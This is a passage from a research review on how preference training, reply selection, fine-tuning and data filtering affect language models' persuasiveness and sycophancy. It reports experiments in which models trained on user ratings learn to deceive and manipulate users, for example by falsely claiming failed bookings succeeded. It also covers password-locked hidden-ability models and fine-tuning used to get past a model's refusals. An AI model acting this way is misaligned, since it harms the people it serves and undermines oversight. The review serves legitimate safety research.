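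| Collection of human preferences | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They describe the preference for agreement as weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. One exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, it trailed by 2.3 points for the same kind of claims.

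A weak preference in the data can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example. This doesn't mean that training would multiply inappropriate agreement by anything like 58, because raters also reward truth and the more agreeable answer may have been better for other reasons.

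Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge instead of these preferences. The judge had grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favor such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favor the opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points, but it was still far smaller than the ideal formula might suggest. It probably overstates the usual effect, since the researchers had picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

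The prompt, as well as training, can cause inappropriate agreement. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 finished chatbots. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. A company can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, which cost nothing to collect. The chatbot is then talking to the person who will rate it, which gives it a new opportunity to influence the rating.

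Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explored how badly this could go. They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users that other language models simulated. The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests. Within a few rounds of training, it began to exploit the way each group of simulated users gave ratings:

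- As a therapist, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that these were fine.
- As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- In political conversations, it strongly agreed with users' views, however extreme.

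The smoking conversations come closest to changing behavior, and they resemble a health campaign with the opposite aim. They are also the least realistic. The experimenters arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from the information it had about them and gave everyone else appropriate answers. This is in effect tailoring, one of the main topics of health-communication research, and the chatbot learned to do it because it earned better ratings. Llama 3's pretraining data probably included material on tailoring, so the result doesn't show that a model could invent it from nothing, but it does show that a developer doesn't have to ask for it.

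Obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the therapist's behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

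The study involved no real people, so it doesn't show how often people would reward such behavior or fall for it. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority would need to do so. They also expect anonymous paid raters to be harder to exploit, because the chatbot knows nothing about them and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder version of the problem reached the public six months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

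OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

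OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. Test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

This is good evidence that user approval can make a real product more sycophantic, although it comes from the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. The company also did not measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's attitudes.

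### Two versions of GPT-4o

In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much two earlier versions of GPT-4o changed attitudes. The version OpenAI released in August 2024 changed them by 8.62 percentage points, and the March 2025 version changed them by 11.76. In a direct comparison within the third experiment, the March version was 3.50 points more persuasive.

This is a large difference for an update, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimate from the general trend across models that 100 times as much pretraining computation would add only 3.19 pp. The March version also did better than GPT-4.5 (10.51 pp) and Grok-3 (9.05 pp), which are probably much bigger models. Because the two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, the researchers attribute the difference to post-training, meaning everything the developer does after pretraining.

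Preference training may not be the cause, because post-training covers much more than that. OpenAI also fine-tunes its chatbots on example answers, and says that each major update to GPT-4o combined many small changes. The details of the March update are not public. It may have made the chatbot better at following instructions, so that it supplied more facts when the experimenters asked for them. The March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Training the chatbot to imitate good examples could produce such an improvement without anyone rewarding convincing answers.

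The version that OpenAI withdrew came out a month after the March version, so these results don't show that the sycophantic chatbot was unusually persuasive.

### Plainer language by default

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked five chatbots to paraphrase short texts from sources such as clickbait, propaganda, election debates and charity appeals. The prompt didn't mention persuasion, and on average each chatbot made the texts sound less persuasive. This suggests that preference training doesn't simply make chatbots more rhetorical. If it did, their ordinary writing should sound more persuasive than people's.

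The researchers scored the texts with a model trained on human judgments of 2,697 pairs. They then asked people to check a batch of paraphrases by Llama 3. On a scale from −3 to 3, where a positive score means that the original sounded more persuasive, the average was 1.13.

Llama 3's plain style was easy to change. When Pauli and colleagues told the model that it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its paraphrases tended to sound more persuasive than the originals, even though the request was the same. The plain style therefore reflects the model's propensity more than its capability.

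Paraphrasing propaganda is also an unusual test, because the source is so loaded that almost any neutral rewording will tone it down. The judges compared how persuasive the texts sounded, not whether they changed anyone's mind, and a calm paragraph full of evidence might persuade more people than an excited one. The study had no base models for comparison, so it can't show that preference training caused the plain style.

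### From approval to changed minds

Evidence, or what looks like evidence, seems to help both in winning approval and in changing attitudes, which is the best reason to expect some overlap between the two. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or long, and their own reading-comprehension model won approval with invented statistics. In the political experiments, chatbots that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. A chatbot that has learned to impress raters with detailed, consistent arguments could use the same arguments to change someone's mind about housing policy.

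Sycophancy is a less promising source of persuasive skill. To change someone's attitude, a chatbot often has to tell them they are wrong, and a preference for agreement discourages that. The chatbots that gave up correct answers at the first objection would have been bad at persuading people who disagreed with them.

But flattery can change people's attitudes by pushing them further in the direction they already lean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI reduced people's prosocial intentions and promoted dependence. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A chatbot with an aim of its own could use this effect when its aim matched what the user already wanted.

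Direct comparisons of attitude change don't settle whether preference training makes models more persuasive. The Llama 2 pilot was small, and preference training had influenced every version it tested. The two versions of GPT-4o differed a good deal, but only OpenAI knows why. Preference training probably helps somewhat with changing attitudes, mainly by making arguments fuller and more coherent. No published experiment appears to have measured how much it helps by training one base model with and without it and comparing how much each version changes people's attitudes.

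For a scientific AI, the overlap may matter less than it does for a political chatbot. Its supervisors will mostly judge whether its results are sound, as Wen's evaluators had to. If the developer trains it on scientists' ratings, it will get practice at convincing the kind of people who are supposed to check it. Removing health-communication papers from its corpus would do little to prevent this. Giving raters more time, better tools and answers they can verify would probably help more, since the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for being correct misled people much less.

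## What targeted training and answer selection reveal about ability already present

Ordinary preference training rewards answers that people approve of. A developer can also train a model directly on what changes people's minds, or leave the model unchanged, have it write several replies, and send only the most promising one. If a little of either makes the model much more persuasive, it probably had most of the ability already.

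Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out an ability that a model has but doesn't normally show. It matters for filtering because a model that seems unpersuasive after health-communication papers are removed from its training data might need only a little elicitation to become persuasive. But training can also teach a model something new, so improvement after training doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability.

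### How to tell elicitation from teaching

One approach is to hide an ability on purpose and see how quickly training restores it. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts without the password, and a few examples were often enough to restore the full ability. This doesn't show that every fast improvement comes from a hidden ability.

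The size of a training set is also an unreliable measure of how much a model learned from it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much usable information a model takes from its training examples, and notes that a model can sometimes learn a lot from a single example. For instance, a model could learn which of two reminder letters worked from one sentence reporting the result.

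*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That few parameters can't store much new knowledge, so most of the improvement must have relied on what the model had already learned.

Giving a model many attempts is another test, and it doesn't change the model at all. If a model solves a problem in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

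1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so repeated attempts can reveal ability that a single attempt would probably miss. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models this way on mathematics and programming in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that much longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, so whether reinforcement learning adds new ability may depend on how much training there is.

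These tests are easy to score in mathematics because the problems have correct answers. A reply about housing policy may convince one person and annoy another, so nobody can read 256 replies and tell which ones are persuasive. Experiments on persuasion therefore have to rely on averages over many people, and their results are less definite.

### Choosing among twelve replies

The best evidence comes from the UK political experiments. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama models write 12 candidate replies at each turn of a conversation. A reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

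The researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained the model to predict, from the part before the cut, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message, their ratings of the conversation, and whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, mainly to stop it from memorizing the examples.

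The same experiment tested supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, both alone and together with selection:

| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 pp | 6.72 pp | 8.97 pp | 9.07 pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 pp | 7.81 pp | 9.76 pp | 9.93 pp |

Selection added an average of 2.32 percentage points (pp) (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75 pp) to a baseline of 7.3 pp. At the rate the researchers found for chat-tuned models, a developer would need about 18 times as much pretraining computation to get the same gain. With selection, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 pp in the same experiment.

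The Llama models' parameters did not change, so the models could already write every reply that participants saw, but they could not select which one to send.

### How much of the gain was already there

A simple calculation shows how much selection can do. Suppose that the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a bell curve. The best of k random replies will then, on average, be this far above the model's mean:

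| Number of replies | Average position of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. A real selector also makes mistakes, which reduces the gain to:

gain = E × ρ × σ

Here E is the number from the table, σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between the selector's scores and that true persuasiveness. If ρ is zero, the selector does no better than choosing at random, however persuasive the best candidate is.

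Nobody has measured ρ for the reward model, but if it were 0.5, each choice among 12 replies would gain about 0.8 standard deviations. If seven turns contribute equally and independently, the gains would total 5.7 single-turn standard deviations, while the ordinary variation over seven turns has a standard deviation of √7, or about 2.6. The selected conversation would therefore be about 2.2 standard deviations better than the model's average one, and the model would do that well without selection about once in 65 conversations. With a perfect selector, the model would match the selected conversation only about once in 120,000.

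Whether an ability is "already present" is a matter of degree. A model can clearly write a reply that it produces once in 12 attempts, but it may almost never produce a whole conversation of such replies without help.

The help came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained further on records of how much real participants had changed their minds in 56,283 conversations. GPT-4o had already learned about people in its original training. No experiment had an ordinary GPT-4o pick the replies, so we can't tell how much the further training added.

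Like health-communication papers, these records pair what someone said with its effect on the listener. The selection result therefore mildly supports the research hypothesis. It suggests that a model trained on general text can write better arguments than it usually does, and that information about what worked may help to find them. But a typical trial report gives average results for a few messages, whereas the reward model had tens of thousands of full conversations, each with its own result. A model trained on every paper in the field might still be much worse than the reward model at predicting how well the next reply will work.

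Extra facts explain only a small part of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection raised the number of checkable claims in the Llama models' conversations by 1.15. At their average of 0.30 percentage points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model may have given higher scores to more relevant claims or to replies that dealt better with the participant's objection, neither of which is measured by counting claims. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

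### Why selection helped commercial models less

For models that their developers had already fine-tuned, selection added an average of 0.63 pp (95% interval 0.21 to 1.05 pp) to a baseline of 9.8 pp. These models showed no benefit in the second experiment and a gain of 0.80 pp in the third. The third experiment used 20 candidates instead of 12, but that should increase the gain by only about 15%.

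Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar. In the formula, this would mean a smaller σ, so a selector couldn't gain much by choosing among 20 replies. Preference training would probably have this effect, because it concentrates a model's answers on those that score highly.

The results for individual models don't fit well with another possible explanation, that the developers had already brought out most of the available ability. In the third experiment, selection added 1.27 pp for GPT-4.5 and 0.98 pp for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but only 0.27 pp for the less persuasive August 2024 version. These differences are uncertain, but they give no sign that the most persuasive models had reached a limit.

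The researchers think they underestimated what selection can do, because all the candidate answers at a given turn followed the same instruction. If the instruction was to tell a story, the reward model could choose the best story for a participant but could not choose a list of facts instead.

### Copying successful conversations

Fine-tuning on successful conversations added 0.26 percentage points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), which was not statistically significant, even though the conversations came from the same experiment as the reward model's training data.

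To find the examples, the researchers discarded conversations with the least persuasive models. They then predicted each remaining participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue, and personal details such as age, education and party. They selected the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude most exceeded the prediction, and used 9,270 of them for training.

One likely problem is that a successful conversation is not always a good one. Some people change their minds easily, or happen to move the slider further the second time. Suppose that the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 pp, while participants' results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15 pp (both invented). The top quarter will then look about 19 pp better than expected, but their true quality will be only:

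1.27 × (3 ÷ 15) × 3 = 0.76 pp

above average. The first number is how far the top quarter of a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations, and the fraction is the correlation between quality and result. Even a model that copied these examples perfectly would gain less than 1 pp.

A reward model has less of this problem. It learns from failures as well as successes, and random differences between listeners tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of conversations. It can also apply what it has learned to the current listener.

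Fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not clearly change persuasiveness. The small Llama model gained more persuasiveness (0.79 pp) than the large one (0.17 pp). This difference could be due to chance, or the small model may have learned something from larger models, since the researchers had excluded its own conversations from the training examples.

### A study in which fine-tuning helped

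Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a clearer benefit. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. The model still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it complied.

Next came supervised fine-tuning on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. For the last stage, the researchers used the same data to make pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had moved its reader more than two points further than the other. They trained the model on these pairs with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model. It tries to minimize:

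(log[π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)] − log[π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)] − 1 ÷ 2τ)²

Here w is the winning argument, l is the losing one, and π_ref is again the model before this stage. The setting τ determines how far training should move the model. With τ = 0.5, one of the values the researchers tried, training aims to make the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's about 2.7 times what it was before.

The 835 participants, all living in the United States, each read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or add judges to the Supreme Court. The models adapted their texts to each reader's profile. The researchers averaged each person's change in agreement across the ten issues.

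| Source of the texts | Average change on the rating scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training and persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| Both of these and IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues express the differences as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For persuasive fine-tuning this is 0.076 ÷ 0.254, or 0.30, and the effect was statistically significant. For IPO, d was 0.03. A rough 95% interval around that runs from −0.18 to 0.24, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. (These values of d would probably be smaller for a single issue, because averaging ten answers removes some of the random variation.)

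The conspiracy training makes the result hard to interpret. The study didn't test the original model or a version with only the persuasive fine-tuning. Training on conspiracy pages may have made the model's arguments worse, in which case fine-tuning on well-written arguments could have restored an ability instead of adding one. The two stages also used different instructions, which were to give a truthful and honest opinion in the first and to make the user's text more persuasive in the second.

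The lack of benefit from IPO is weak evidence too. Supervised fine-tuning had already used the same data ten times, so the model may have had little more to learn from it. Also, if each argument's score came from one reader, many of the winning arguments probably scored higher because of who read them.

The most worrying result is that GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even though it had a persuasive prompt and the same personal information as the other models. Related models changed attitudes substantially in much larger experiments, so either the prompt failed to draw out GPT-4's ability or the test was not very sensitive. In a follow-up analysis that adjusted for participants' starting attitudes, GPT-4 was between 0.10 and 0.15 points ahead of neutral text, and IPO was behind supervised fine-tuning. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the simple averages unless the groups began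 with quite different attitudes. The researchers also didn't preregister the study, which they call an oversight, although they say they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Hackenburg's Llama models had already been trained on 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and they changed attitudes by 7.3 percentage points before any persuasive training. Dalmiere's model had more room to improve because its most recent training had taught it to imitate conspiracy websites.

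The training examples also differed. Anthropic's collection includes arguments by people and by Claude models much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so the fine-tuning may have passed on some of their skill. Most of Hackenburg's examples were conversations with GPT-4o, which was also more persuasive than the Llama models. But the Llama models had already learned to imitate ChatGPT, so they may have had less to learn from conversations with another OpenAI model. Copying the form of a single written argument is also easier than learning from transcripts how to respond to a new person over seven turns.

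The effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how the model's usual writing compares with the training examples. Neither study shows that fine-tuning let a model write anything it couldn't have written before. Researchers could test this by taking many samples from the model before fine-tuning and checking whether any were as persuasive as those it wrote afterward.

### Training on likes

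Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) used much more data in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other, but where one had received clearly more likes. They included the pairs in PersuasionBench, a set of tests for language models, and in the training data for Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters.

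Before fine-tuning, Vicuna picked the more successful tweet in a pair 50.1% of the time when given five examples, which is about chance. GPT-4o reached 62.1% with ten examples. After fine-tuning on material from 3 million tweets, Vicuna reached 80.9%, and 77.3% on companies that were not in its training data.

This looks more like teaching than elicitation. The training was extensive, and the model began with no measurable ability at the task. Professional knowledge may not have helped much either. Singh and colleagues examined over 1,000 advertisements from a large company and found no significant correlation between how much the marketers spent on each one and how well it performed. If experts can't predict which advertisements will work, a model is unlikely to learn to do so from their writing, and records of results become more valuable.

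The evidence that the trained model could also write better tweets is weaker, because another language model judged most of them. The judge gave Vicuna an Elo rating of 1,293 after training, compared with 877 before and 1,251 for GPT-4o. The lead over GPT-4o means winning about 56% of comparisons. But the judge was trained on the same collection of tweets, including those set aside for testing, so it may have favored a model that had learned the same preferences.

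Likes are a real human response, but they don't measure attitude change. People may like a tweet because it offers a discount or has a picture of a dog, and many of them were probably already customers.

### Simulated listeners and unprompted attempts

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to persuade other language models. It builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which the persuader can't lie but can choose what the listener finds out.

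In the standard example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which is 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing how the investigation works.

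Reinforcement learning made small models significantly better at this kind of persuasion. The training rewarded them when the listener's opinion moved, so they didn't need a text explaining how to move it. But the listener was also a language model, and a method that works on one may exploit a weakness that people don't have. The small models had also been through ordinary pretraining, so the study doesn't show whether they learned new strategies or started using familiar ones more often.

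*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade without being asked, rather than how well they do it. Adjusting a model's internal activity to strengthen particular personality traits did not reliably increase these attempts, but supervised fine-tuning did. Models fine-tuned on persuasion about harmless topics also tried to persuade more often on controversial and harmful ones.

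The study gives developers a reason to be careful when making a scientific AI conversational, because a few thousand examples of friendly health advice might give it a habit of trying to persuade people about other things. The study does not show that the attempts at persuasion it examined would have changed a real person's mind.

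## What removing documents from pretraining data does and does not remove

If a little training or selection can bring out an ability that a model already has, a developer who wants the model to lack that ability has to prevent the model from ever learning it. Developers try to do this by filtering pretraining data. Filtering can work very well for precise scientific facts, but it works less well for habits such as insulting people, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

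Persuasion involves both facts and habits. The filtering experiments measured knowledge and harmful behavior, not persuasion, so any conclusion from them about removing health-communication papers is an inference.

### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers begin with automatic checks that take little compute. The simplest are lists of banned websites and words. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that these lists can remove a lot of harmless text by accident. For instance, a list that included "framing" would remove advice on framing pictures along with research on loss framing.

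More careful filters add a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document is about the unwanted subject. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted documents but also more documents about other subjects.

When the unwanted subject is rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly unrelated documents. Take a hypothetical scientific corpus of 1 million papers, of which 2,000 are about health communication. If the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the filter removes 1,900 health-communication papers and 19,960 others. More than nine in ten of the removed papers are about something else, but the developer may well accept this because it loses only 2% of the papers on other subjects.

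Health-communication papers should be fairly easy to find, because journal names and phrases such as "fear appeal" or "motivational interviewing" would identify many of them. Persuasive writing in general is harder to find because it has no such labels. For example, a letter asking for donations may never use the word "persuade".

### Filtering out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could stop a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. It measured the model's knowledge with harmless questions on topics close to the dangerous subject.

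A Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept any document in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms. In the two-stage version, a classifier then reviewed the rest, which took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model. The strong filter skipped this review and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

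The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. For the filtered models, they used a little of the remaining text twice so that all the models had the same amount of training.

The public test of this knowledge was easy to cheat, since always choosing the longest of the four possible answers gave a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a format in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop noticeably.

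Anyone with a copy of a model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining on the removed subject, over ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining did. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. This suggests that a developer could fine-tune a filtered model on ordinary conversations without restoring the facts, if the conversations don't contain them.

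For comparison, 300 million tokens is nearly twice a generous estimate of the entire health-communication literature. If persuasion depended on facts of this kind, it might be hard to restore even by retraining a filtered model on every paper in the field. But persuading people requires far less than the whole literature, and much of what it requires is not in those papers.

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given that summary. A safeguard that disrupts how a trained model processes the subject did prevent this, but no defense worked when the model was both retrained and given the information.

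O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it exposed them to the topic. A developer probably shouldn't count on replacing persuasion research with misleading versions of it.

The experiment tested recall of facts in fairly small models that had no chat training. The researchers also didn't have to define what to remove, because they took their definition from an existing test. A filter for persuasion would need a definition that settled many borderline cases, such as a report on a vaccine trial that describes how the doctors persuaded people to take part.

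### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model's training while keeping biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. In the most thorough version, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the original token.

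To measure the effect, they asked how much computation the filtering had in effect wasted:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. This means that a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model with less than a seven-thousandth of the training. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

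Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training rather than at the beginning. A developer who takes an ordinary base model and filters only the scientific text added later should therefore expect a much weaker effect.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities barely changed, although token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

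Their answers to common health questions, graded by Claude Sonnet 4, also became much worse. Token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant according to the main text, but up to 20 times less correct and 3 times less coherent and relevant according to a figure caption. Document filtering did less damage in both accounts.

Some of the bad answers were still fluent. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another recommended regular "lung cleaning" as part of treating lung cancer. Filtering had removed the medical facts but left these models able to write text that reads like health advice. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the political experiments, so a larger model missing the same facts might convince someone who knew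 nothing about the disease. However, most adults would notice these particular mistakes, and many of the other answers were repetitive or irrelevant.

### What the medical experiment implies for persuasion

Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments and drugs, but excludes psychology, public health and health education. A page about encouraging vaccination could therefore lose its sentences on how vaccines work and keep its advice on talking to doubtful parents. The filter removed much of the medical evidence and probably left most of the advice on how to persuade, which is the opposite of what removing health-communication papers would do.

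A chatbot filtered in this way would probably be much worse at persuading people about health, because it would have few correct facts to offer and would sometimes fail to write a sensible answer. It would probably be about as persuasive as an unfiltered chatbot on housing or immigration, because the filtering left its other knowledge intact. Nobody has tested either prediction on people.

The developer of a scientific AI has little use for this result, because the system needs the medical knowledge. The experiment also can't show how much persuasiveness a model would lose if a developer removed the advice and left the evidence. But it shows that removing a subject can have a large effect on conversations about that subject and little effect on others. So if removing health-communication papers has any effect, it would most likely appear in conversations about health.

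### Why filtering works less well for toxicity

Developers have filtered insulting and hateful text out of training data for years, with less impressive results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the data depending on the model.

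Li and colleagues found that base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, so leaving it out helped at first. But including it made toxicity easier to control later. The researchers identified patterns in each model's internal activity that distinguished toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic patterns as the model wrote. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained only on clean text. The benefit held only up to a point, and the researchers don't recommend a share of 4chan text as high as 25%.

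They suggest that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model forms a clearer concept of toxicity, which developers can suppress with less damage.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with other methods. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had graded for safety, and used another model to rewrite harmful pages as explanations of why the content was harmful. They also added examples of polite refusals and lessons in ethics, and put warning tags on harmful passages. With these changes combined, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%.

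That result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that both of these research teams found that models with filtered pretraining data and safety training were sometimes easier to trick than models with safety training alone. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests of models from *Safety Pretraining*, filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

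### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this difference arises because filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model can't easily guess the result of a particular laboratory experiment, but it can insult someone with words it learned anywhere. The studies they compare differ in their models, filters and tests, so something else could explain the pattern.

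The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. Health communication fits neither category very well, because it is a small body of knowledge and the purpose of removing it is to change how the model behaves.

Rathi and Radford's work on refusals helps explain why the type of text matters. They fine-tuned their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't decline noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, because toxic text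 uses familiar words in an unpleasant way.

Persuasive text also consists mostly of ordinary words. "You'd be doing your sister a favor" contains no technical term, and whether it is manipulative depends on who says it and why. A filter could detect the phrase "loss frame" much more reliably than it could detect a loss-framed sentence.

### Which parts of persuasion a filter could remove

Persuasion involves knowledge, skill and propensity, and the hypothesis makes different predictions about each. The last column of this table gives judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements, and assumes the corpus is otherwise ordinary.

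| Part of persuasion | Where a model can learn it | Likely effect of removing health-communication papers |
|---|---|---|
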